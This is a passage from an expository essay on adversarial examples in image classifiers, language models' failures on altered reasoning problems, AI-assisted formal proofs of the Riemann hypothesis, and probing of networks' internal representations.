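|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Standard training on the robustified set | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Standard training on the control set | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Training on the robustified pictures helped the network a lot against the weaker attack but hardly at all against the stronger one. Crawford and colleagues found that the robustified set still contains non-robust features, which the new network learned. Ilyas and colleagues therefore overstated their result when they wrote that they had effectively removed such features. Their experiment still shows that a network's vulnerability depends on the training pictures as well as the training method.

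The other set is more surprising because its labels look wrong to people. Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, chose a different category, and changed the picture slightly so that a standard network put it in that category. They then labelled the picture with the new category. On CIFAR-10, the permitted change was less than 0.01 per colour value if spread evenly, so a person would see, for example, an ordinary frog labelled "truck".

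They trained new networks on these pictures and tested the networks on unaltered, correctly labeled pictures. Restricted ImageNet, the second collection they used, groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad categories of animal.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
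| Altered pictures, same target for every picture of a category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The networks learned to classify ordinary pictures even though a person would consider every picture they were trained on mislabelled.

The last row is the most informative. Suppose every frog in the training set is labeled "horse" and every horse is labeled "ship". The network can fit the "horse" labels by relying on either the visible frog or the faint pattern the attack added. An ordinary picture of a horse also contains a faint pattern associated with "horse", but a network that relies on the visible animal will answer "ship". The network can only be right by relying on the faint pattern, and on CIFAR-10 it was right 43.7% of the time.

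This also answers an objection to the random-target set, that the attack could have slightly strengthened visible features of the target category and so given the new network some legitimate evidence. With fixed targets, visible features lead to wrong answers. Another objection is that the new network might just copy the old one through its answers. In a reply to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues point out that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights and could only be copying features, as they claim.

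Shared features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures altered using one network, a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these pictures.

### Why both sides cite the result

Defenders of neural networks can point out that the static contains patterns that hold in new photographs, and that the network found them without help. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. On this view, the network labels the panda differently from people because it uses different evidence, and its answer looks foolish only because people can't see that evidence.

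Critics can accept all of this and say it confirms the claim about cues. The network learned something true about the photographs, but when the visible animal and a faint pattern indicated different labels, it often chose the label that matched the pattern. This is a shortcut, like recognising cows by the grass or pneumonia by the hospital's metal tokens.

The critics' case would be stronger if the patterns had nothing to do with the animals. The patterns might be artefacts of how people collected the photographs, or small parts of meaningful things, such as the texture of a nose or whiskers. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested which explanation was right. They trained networks on the mislabelled pictures, where only non-robust features were useful, and tested them on robustified pictures, where only robust features should be useful.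 If the non-robust features were separate artefacts, the networks should have done no better than chance.

With random targets, the networks scored 21–23% on CIFAR-10 and 24–31% on the nine animal categories. In the stricter test, which used fixed targets to make visible features misleading, they scored 11–14% on CIFAR-10, barely above chance, and 22–24% on the animal categories, about twice chance. Springer and colleagues concluded that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the same patterns that people use.

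A later finding by Crawford and colleagues weakens this test, because a network could also beat chance by using non-robust features left in the robustified pictures. But they think these features survive because robust features are partly built from non-robust ones, which is close to what Springer and colleagues had proposed. If so, the network's evidence is fragile but still related to the animal.

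### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can succeed without using any pattern that networks share. He trained a target network and ten others that differed from it only in their random starting weights. At each step, his method changed the picture to push the target towards the wrong category while keeping the other ten on the right one. This should cancel any pattern that all the networks have learned and leave only flaws specific to the target.

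The attack still fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, but it made a freshly trained network predict the same wrong category only 0.8% of the time. The standard attack's rates were 99.6% and 52.1%.

Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with labels that look wrong to people, using the next category in the list as the target. A new network trained on standard adversarial examples classified 23.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 2.5% for one trained on Nakkiran's examples. The second network gave the category after the right one 75.9% of the time, as expected if it had learned from the visible objects and their wrong labels.

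Nakkiran also built a case where overfitting alone makes a network vulnerable to adversarial examples. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on brightness can withstand changes of up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then reversed its classification of almost every test picture. After a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels, the network was robust.

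Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because every collection of pictures has such features. Suppose one pixel is exactly mid-grey in every natural picture. We can add 200 times that pixel's deviation from mid-grey to the bright-patch feature from the example of planes and dogs. The new feature gives the same answers as the patch on natural pictures, but changing that pixel by 0.01 shifts the feature by 2 and reverses its answer. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged that their definition includes such combinations. They rely on the experiment instead, since a network couldn't learn to classify natural pictures from changes to a pixel that never varies in them.

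Ilyas and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's examples and replied that they had never claimed that useful features cause all adversarial examples. As long as some attacks use such features, fixing a network's flaws won't eliminate adversarial examples. They also noted that his examples don't transfer to other networks and that a new network trained on them learns nothing useful, which supports the link between transfer and useful features.

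In a 2026 study, Crawford and colleagues estimate how common each cause is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and measured how much an attack changed the copies' combined answer. On their scale, 1 means that the altered picture differs from the original as much as two ordinary pictures from the two categories do, and a value near 0 means that the attack affected only the attacked network. They call cases near 0 "adversarial bugs".

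In a standard CIFAR-10 network, 64% of successful attacks with changes of up to 1/255 scored below 0.1. The share fell to 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the usual size in robustness tests. So most attacks that researchers study seem to use features that networks share, while the smallest ones mostly exploit flaws in individual networks. Attacks that exploit these flaws are also less stable. When Crawford and colleagues slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured pictures made by a method like Nakkiran's, the network returned to the right answer in 86% of cases, compared with 4.5% for standard adversarial examples.

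The method treats whatever several networks share as a property of the data, but networks with the same architecture and training could also share a flaw.

### Meaningful features that interfere

A third explanation locates the problem in how a network stores its features. A layer with *n* units has *n* dimensions, and each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. Only *n* directions can be at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than that if it lets their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The cost is interference. If feature *i* has direction $v_i$ (of length 1) and activity $a_i$, reading off feature *j* gives

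$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The first term is the feature itself and the rest is interference. For instance, three features in two dimensions can have directions 120° apart, so that every pair overlaps by −0.5. When only one feature is active, the other two get a value of −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. The arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

An attacker can make unrelated features occur together. Suppose the direction for "whiskers" overlaps by 0.1 with the direction for each of 100 unrelated features. As in the linear calculation for pixels, small changes add up. Activating each of these features by only 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for whiskers, as much as if whiskers were fully present.

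Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea by varying superposition in small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when the features are rarer, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features occurred. More superposition made the networks more vulnerable, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Conversely, adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit, and in the networks they compared, the standard one had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

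Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether changing robustness changes superposition, not the reverse. They took ResNet18 networks that had been through adversarial training of different strengths and trained a sparse autoencoder on each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of active features. The more robust the ResNet18 was, the more accurate the reconstruction, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. They also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many unrelated features.

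The ResNet18 evidence is indirect, because adversarial training might make the network drop its non-robust features. The network would then have fewer features to store, and the autoencoder would do better even if interference had never caused the errors.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from the mislabelled training set because the static activates interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. Ilyas and colleagues hold that a network fooled by static has found a real pattern that people can't see. If the superposition account is right, the network may instead have a detector for whiskers much like ours, which the attacker has triggered through many other detectors. The adversarial example would then reveal a fault in how the network stores the concept, rather than show that it lacks the concept.

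In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) show that interference alone can make a network vulnerable to attack. In their artificial task, each input is evidence for one category and the right answer is the category with the most total evidence, so they can recalculate the right answer after an attack and confirm that the network is wrong. A network that had to represent the categories in too few dimensions was vulnerable, and its geometry predicted the attacks. The similarity between predicted and actual changes was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score 0. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the networks' geometries differed and 98% of the time when they were alike.

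Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. The classifier with 1,000 weights is vulnerable without it. That classifier computes a single score, so there is nothing to interfere with it, but changing each input by 0.01 can still reverse its answer.

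### How robust image classifiers are now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, an ordinary network's accuracy falls from 94.8% to 0.0%. An adversarially trained network from 2018 is 44.0% accurate under attack. The leaderboard's best network is 73.7% accurate under attack and 93.7% accurate on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, the best accuracy under attack is 42.7%.

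*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best robust ImageNet network classifies 62.1% of pictures correctly under adversarial changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. This figure may be slightly too high, because a stronger attack reduced the score of a CIFAR-10 network built with the same technique from 75.3% to 73.1%. The ImageNet network classifies 78.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary network. On average, robust ImageNet networks are 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than even ordinary networks with the same architecture. Bunzel notes that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

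These scores cover only one kind of attack at a time. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), one benchmark tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, and accuracy under the worst of these attacks was below random guessing. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein also re-examined more than 50 defended models with better tests and found nearly all of them less robust than reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

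Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, predict that larger networks and more data will slowly raise robustness on CIFAR-10 to at most about 90%. They estimate that people would score about the same, because some attacks change a picture so much that it no longer fits its label.

The progress since 2018 counts against the strongest version of the critics' argument. The robust networks are still fitted functions, so a fitted function doesn't have to be as vulnerable as the ordinary network, which scored 0.0%. But the best CIFAR-10 network still loses 20 points to changes that usually leave the object perfectly recognisable, and nobody has yet removed the weakness without lowering accuracy on unaltered images.

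### Images that only the network can read

Borji studied the opposite kind of error, using an attack that must change a picture by at least a set amount, rather than at most, while the network keeps the answer it correctly gave for the original. As this minimum grows, the object disappears into coloured noise.

In a trial with CIFAR-10 pictures, five people recognised 85% of the unaltered pictures but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones, and they chose "cannot tell" for 83% of the latter. The network's accuracy stayed at 100%, with almost complete confidence. Borji kept only pictures that the network still classified correctly, so its 100% accuracy doesn't measure an ability to see through noise.

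Other networks also failed to recognise many of the objects. A second network's accuracy fell from 93% to 49%, and that of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, fell to 24%. With larger photographs from ImageNet, a second network recognised almost none of the most heavily altered images. The first network keeps its answer because of patterns largely specific to that network, unlike those in Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled set. Adversarial training didn't help either. A network that withstood 45% of ordinary attacks was vulnerable to this one every time.

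A classifier with ten categories has to put every possible picture into one of them, and most possible pictures look like noise, so we should expect its "frog" region to contain pictures in which nobody can see a frog. The near-total confidence is harder to justify, because the network could have spread its probabilities evenly over the ten categories.

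## Language models on altered problems and on unsolved ones

Researchers can alter a text problem in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, although readers can notice the changes, unlike faint static in an image. Many language models have got such altered problems wrong, and critics cite these failures as evidence that the models only pick up superficial cues. But in 2026, language models also helped prove mathematical statements that nobody had been able to prove before. It is hard to explain how a system that only picks up superficial cues could do that, or why a system that can do it would get a school problem wrong because of an irrelevant remark.

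### Word cues in arguments and sentence pairs

In 2019 BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, seemed to follow arguments almost as well as people do. Each item in one test gave a claim and a reason, and asked which of two further statements, called warrants, connected them. In one item, the claim was that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason was that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant was that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one was that they all do. In its best run, BERT got 77% of the items right, compared with 80% for people with no training in the task.

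Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted this result because the task seemed to require world knowledge that it didn't supply. They found that some words were more common in the right warrants than in the wrong ones. When only one of the two warrants contained "not", choosing that one was right 61% of the time, and this rule applied to 64% of the items. When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claims and reasons the warrants were meant to connect, its best run still scored 71%.

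To remove the cues, Niven and Kao added a second copy of every test item with the claim reversed, which swapped the right and wrong warrants. For the reversed claim that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. A rule based only on the warrants picks the same one both times, so it is right exactly once per pair and scores 50%. BERT averaged 50%, and its best run scored 53%.

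Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". This is fair for the networks they trained, since any working rule for comparing a warrant with a claim would have beaten chance. Their result doesn't show what BERT could have learned from better data than 1,210 examples full of cues.

A second study from the same year predicted the wrong rules in advance. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked at models that judge whether one sentence implies another. They suspected the models of three shortcuts:

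- A sentence implies any other sentence made of its words. By this rule, "the nurse thanked the pilot" implies "the pilot thanked the nurse".
- A sentence implies any unbroken run of its words, so "the letter from the nurse arrived" implies "the nurse arrived".
- A sentence implies any complete clause inside it, so "unless it rained, the match went ahead" implies "it rained".

These rules often give the right answer, as when "the nurse slept and the pilot left" implies "the pilot left". McCoy and colleagues built a test with many sentence pairs where the rules give the wrong answer. BERT and the other models, all trained on the same standard collection of sentence pairs, did very poorly. Because the researchers knew which answer each rule would produce, the errors are evidence that the models were using these particular rules, as well as evidence of a weakness.

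Both studies concern networks trained for one narrow task. Later language models answer questions without special training for each test, so they are less likely to pick up a cue from one small collection of examples. Researchers who doubted these models instead tested them on altered versions of questions that the models usually got right.

### School mathematics with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a public collection of over 8,000 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of its test problems, but they might have seen some of them in training.

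In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each that kept the same solution steps. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, such as a discount on any phone bill over $10, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but isn't.

In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

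| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that every model did worse with new names and numbers, but in their own results o1-mini did slightly better and GPT-4o scored the same. The drops in the smaller models may be partly due to chance. A model that solves 87% of such problems in the long run will typically score three or four points above or below that on a sample of 100, but Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the scores on the original problems as exact. They acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant under a test other researchers prefer, which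 allows for this uncertainty. *GSM-Symbolic* was still under dispute in 2026, when *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) critically re-evaluated it.

The researchers were also struck by how much the scores varied between versions. Gemma's best and worst scores on sets of 100 problems were more than 12 points apart, though the sets differed only in names and numbers. Luck alone could produce this much variation. If Gemma had a 79% chance of solving each problem, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the actual figure was 3. Still, the variation means that Gemma could solve a problem with one set of numbers and fail it with another, which someone who knew the method would do only through carelessness.

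The drops in accuracy caused by irrelevant clauses are much better evidence, because they are far too large to be luck. Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed the models eight solved versions of the same problem first, without the irrelevant clause, but this hardly helped most of them. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to turn certain phrases into operations, such as "discount" into multiplication, because nearly everything in a school problem usually matters to the answer. If so, the models were relying on a shortcut, much as the cow classifier relied on grass.

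One could defend the kiwi answer, since anyone used to school problems might assume the small kiwis were mentioned for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test schoolchildren, and people make mistakes on reworded problems too. The defence is weaker for another of their examples, which gives a shopping list at today's prices and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The bill comes to $291, but o1-preview, the strongest model they tested, took off 10% and answered $261.90.

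Stronger models now seem to handle most such changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports tests on the same 100 problems, with seven kinds of alteration, each at several strengths. Distracting text still had an effect, but only the performance of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed. The stronger models also handled most changes of wording and format. This counts against the 2024 paper's hypothesis that language models can't reason logically, at least as a claim about all language models. It doesn't fully refute the hypothesis, because the altered problems had been public for almost two years and newer models may have trained on problems like them.

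### Puzzles of increasing size

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with standard models from the same companies. They tested the models on puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In one, the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

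The result looks damaging because the same rules apply to three disks and to ten. One might expect a system that had grasped the method to slow down as the puzzle grew, but not to fail completely.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote according to its human co-author, objects to the way the researchers measured success. One objection concerns the length of the answers. A stack of *N* disks takes at least

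$$2^N-1$$

moves, which is 1,023 moves for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. If a model uses ten tokens to write down a move, fifteen disks need over 300,000 tokens, and a model that can't write that much in one answer fails whether or not it knows the method. Other puzzles had no solution at all. For example, six pairs of travellers can't cross a river under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three, so every answer to that puzzle counts as a failure. The reply also argues that a long solution isn't necessarily a difficult one. A program of a few lines can print every move of the disk puzzle, and the researchers could have accepted such a program as an answer.

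Occasional errors would also produce a sudden collapse. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.999 will complete the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, 36% of the time. For fifteen disks, its chance is less than one in a hundred trillion. A model whose accuracy collapses to zero may therefore still know the rule and apply it almost perfectly.

The failures are still good evidence that the reasoning models of 2025 couldn't reliably carry out very long exact procedures in a single answer. Shojaee and colleagues also called the limitation fundamental, which the experiment couldn't establish.

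### Two results about prime numbers

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. Around a large number *x*, roughly one number in ln *x* is prime, and adding up these odds gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to *n*. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, under the hypothesis, the actual count stays about as close to this estimate as if chance had decided separately whether each number was prime. The difference then can't grow much faster than √*n*. Up to one million, for example, the estimate is about 78,628 primes and the actual count is 78,498, a difference of 130, while √*n* is 1,000.

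On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. He says that he and Claude were working on a combination of two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and that he found the right setting for trying it on the real problem. Claude then took over more and more of the work and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

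He gives one example for mathematicians. An older argument by Stepanov proves a version of the hypothesis for functions instead of whole numbers. It depends on multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point. For example, (*x* − 1)² is zero twice at *x* = 1. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested a chain of length √*X* for a sum of length *X*.

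People had a smaller part in a result from August. The Riemann hypothesis states that infinitely many points, the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and an unreleased Claude model raised the figure to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of asking the model to resolve the hypothesis itself. Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then studied the work to understand it, and another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version.

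Both accounts of how much humans contributed come from the company that sells Claude or from one of its employees, and outsiders can't easily check them.

### Why retrieval can't explain the proofs

Language models can recite long passages from their training data, but they can only recite what somebody has written down. Nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude could not have memorized one.

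There was one unpublished attempt, a 940-page draft by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo, which Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted on the same day as Alpöge's proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that readers pointed out problems in the draft within hours. Mowshowitz describes its approach as distinct. Even if Claude had had access to the draft, copying its faulty argument would not have produced a proof that passes a computer check.

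This reasoning applies to the whole proof, not to its parts. The working guide for readers in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the published results that the proof uses. So Claude may well have recalled many of these results, as a mathematician would, but it can't have recalled how to combine them to reach this conclusion.

### What a computer check establishes

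People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. This one was much easier to verify. By the next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified it as correct. They had checked four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
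2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem at the end of the proof is exactly that statement. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The fourth check needs several programs because a checker can have bugs. Aaronson mentions that past bugs in Lean allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false proof. In Rubinstein's separate check, the main theorems depended on 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results, and on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

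These checks remove any reasonable doubt that the proof is correct, but they don't show how anyone found it. The checkers would accept the same file if Claude had seen why the theorem is true, if a program had found the proof by chance after trillions of attempts, or if Alpöge had written it all himself.

A readable explanation wouldn't necessarily settle this either, because it may describe a different argument from the one that passed the formal check. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on another AI proof of 2026, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. OpenAI published a written proof together with a Lean proof, and the three researchers show that the two don't correspond.

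### Search, guidance and recombination

Gary Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but he argued that people were misreading it in Marcus (2026), *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*. He compared it to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which he regards as a special-purpose use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else.

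A proof checker makes brute force far more effective. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and a program guesses each step correctly once in a hundred tries. Without a checker, the program has to get every step right in one attempt, which has a 1 in $10^{2000}$ chance of happening. If a checker can confirm each step before the program goes on, the program needs about a hundred tries per step, or 100,000 in total.

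But Lean can only confirm that a step is valid, not that it helps prove the theorem. Endless valid statements have nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis, and a program that collected them at random would never reach it, so something has to choose the intermediate goals. Alpöge says he chose the first of them and Claude chose many of the later ones, including the length of the chain of theta lifts. If his account is accurate, brute force is at most part of the explanation.

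The proof's length is weaker evidence of brute force than it first seemed. Marcus cited Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this was a joke, that the real figure was about 60,000, and that most of those pages were probably unnecessary. A shortened version followed on 25 November.

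Marcus also stressed the human guidance and thought that current AI could not have found the proof alone. That seems right, so the proof is evidence about what Alpöge and Claude can do together. Human guidance is less convincing as a general explanation of AI's mathematical results. The August result needed much less of it, and Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

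He also points out that hundreds of people or more spent years writing Mathlib, and that Lean is a symbolic system that follows explicit rules, not a neural network. Marcus has argued since at least 2018 that deep learning needs to work alongside such systems, and the proof fits that view fairly well. The use of Lean and Mathlib also limits what the proof can show about neural networks on their own, though the network still had to supply something for Lean to check.

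Other critics would say that the model only recombined methods that people had invented. There is evidence that it did recombine them. According to Torres's summary of his comments to Quanta, number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes another AI-assisted proof, about fluids with no outside force, that Alpöge released that day with Tristan Buckmaster. That proof computes an approximate solution and then shows that an exact one lies close by, which is one of the routes that experts expected to work.

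Mathematicians also recombine existing results. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that they build on their predecessors' work and routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. So recombination alone can't be a sign that understanding is missing, since most mathematicians do it too.

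This reply removes an objection, but it doesn't show that Claude combines ideas for the same reasons a mathematician would. If every proof that relies on earlier theorems counts as recombination, the word doesn't distinguish Claude from anyone else who proves theorems. Critics could strengthen the objection by naming a kind of result that recombination can't produce.

### The medallists' statement

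On 11 September 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Out of context, this sounds like a claim that AI systems solve problems without understanding them.

The declaration is about the goals of mathematics. The medallists accept that language models can solve major open problems in many fields. They object that companies use famous problems as a benchmark and rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work. They want to protect the understanding that mathematicians and their students have of the subject. Their complaint would apply equally to a person who published correct proofs that nobody else could follow.

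In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check step by step, from intelligible proofs, which give people ideas they can grasp, explain and reuse. This related distinction bears on the dispute over neural networks. They argue that in the past, nobody could have produced an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true, so a long correct proof was good evidence that its author understood something. They think AI can produce such a proof without that understanding.

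If they are right, we can't simply apply the old inference to Claude. But we also can't infer that Claude had no grasp of the ideas in the 17 million lines of Lean just because people have difficulty reading them.

### From results to methods

The kiwi problems and the Riemann proof conflict less than they seem to, partly because they involve different systems. The models that subtracted the small kiwis date from 2024, and the proof came more than two years later.

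The school problems also counted a model's first answer, whereas in Lean a wrong step produces an error and the model can try again. The final file doesn't show the failed attempts. A model that relies on a bad shortcut in one step out of ten will often fail a word problem with several steps, but with enough attempts it could still complete a formal proof. Success with a checker is therefore good evidence that a model can find correct steps and weaker evidence that it does so reliably.

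In a well-designed experiment, a model's failures can reveal a lot about the rule that produced them. The mirrored arguments showed that BERT's choices didn't depend on the claim in any useful way, and McCoy and colleagues could compare the errors with the ones their three rules predicted. A collapse on long puzzles is less informative, since the model could have failed because it didn't know the rule, made an occasional slip or ran out of space.

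The proofs are strong evidence against explaining the models' success by lookup or by simple word cues. A lookup table can't contain a proof that nobody has written, and no simple word cue could guide a model through over a million connected definitions and results. It is therefore very hard to claim that language models in general rely on such cues, although a given model may still do so on a given task. The models could still be using any of several other methods, from something like a mathematician's grasp of the problem to a very good sense of which known technique to try next. Nanda and colleagues could read the method for modular addition from the network's weights, but a Lean file contains only the finished argument, not the internal activity that produced it.

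## Reading and editing a network's internal states

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can record every number that passes between its layers, change some of them and run the network again. Researchers do this to find out how a network reaches its answers, which they can't tell from the answers alone. Working out what, if anything, the numbers represent is difficult.

### When an internal state represents something

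Engineers often call any internal state of a network a "representation". In that sense all networks have representations, and the word settles nothing. Philosophers of cognitive science are stricter, and in 2023 Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, drew three criteria from their work. A pattern of activity represents a property of the input if

1. the pattern carries information about the property,
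2. the system uses this information to do its task, and
3. the pattern can be wrong about the property.

Harding imagines a language model that has to pick out ungrammatical sentences and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. For this to be true, the model must have an internal state that normally differs between nouns and verbs, its later layers must use that difference, and "waltzes" must have produced the state that verbs normally produce.

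Almost anything can meet the first criterion. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, we might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

The third criterion is more controversial. *Use and usability* (2026) discusses a detector that responds to faces and also to objects that look like faces, such as some electrical sockets. If we consider only information, the detector makes no mistake about a socket, because its activity correctly indicates "a face or something like one". We can call the response an error only if we assume that the detector is for finding faces, or fix a way of reading its activity that sometimes gives the wrong answer. *Representation in large language models* (2025) would leave the criterion out,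 since misrepresentation explains nothing by itself, and also objects to tying representation to a particular task. In neural networks, errors are at least fairly easy to define, because engineers know what they trained the network to do.

### Probes and control tasks

To check the first criterion, researchers train a probe. They run the network on many inputs whose property they already know, such as words labelled as nouns or verbs, and record the activity *h* of one layer. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the activity by adjustable weights and converts the results into probabilities:

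$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b).$$

If the probe gives the right label for inputs that it didn't train on, the layer carries information about the property.

But a more powerful probe may itself compute much of the information it seems to find in the network. A list of chess moves determines where every piece stands, so a network that only stored the list would carry full information about the board, and a large enough probe could learn to replay the moves. This is why researchers looking for world models usually want a simple mapping from internal states to states of the world, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out.

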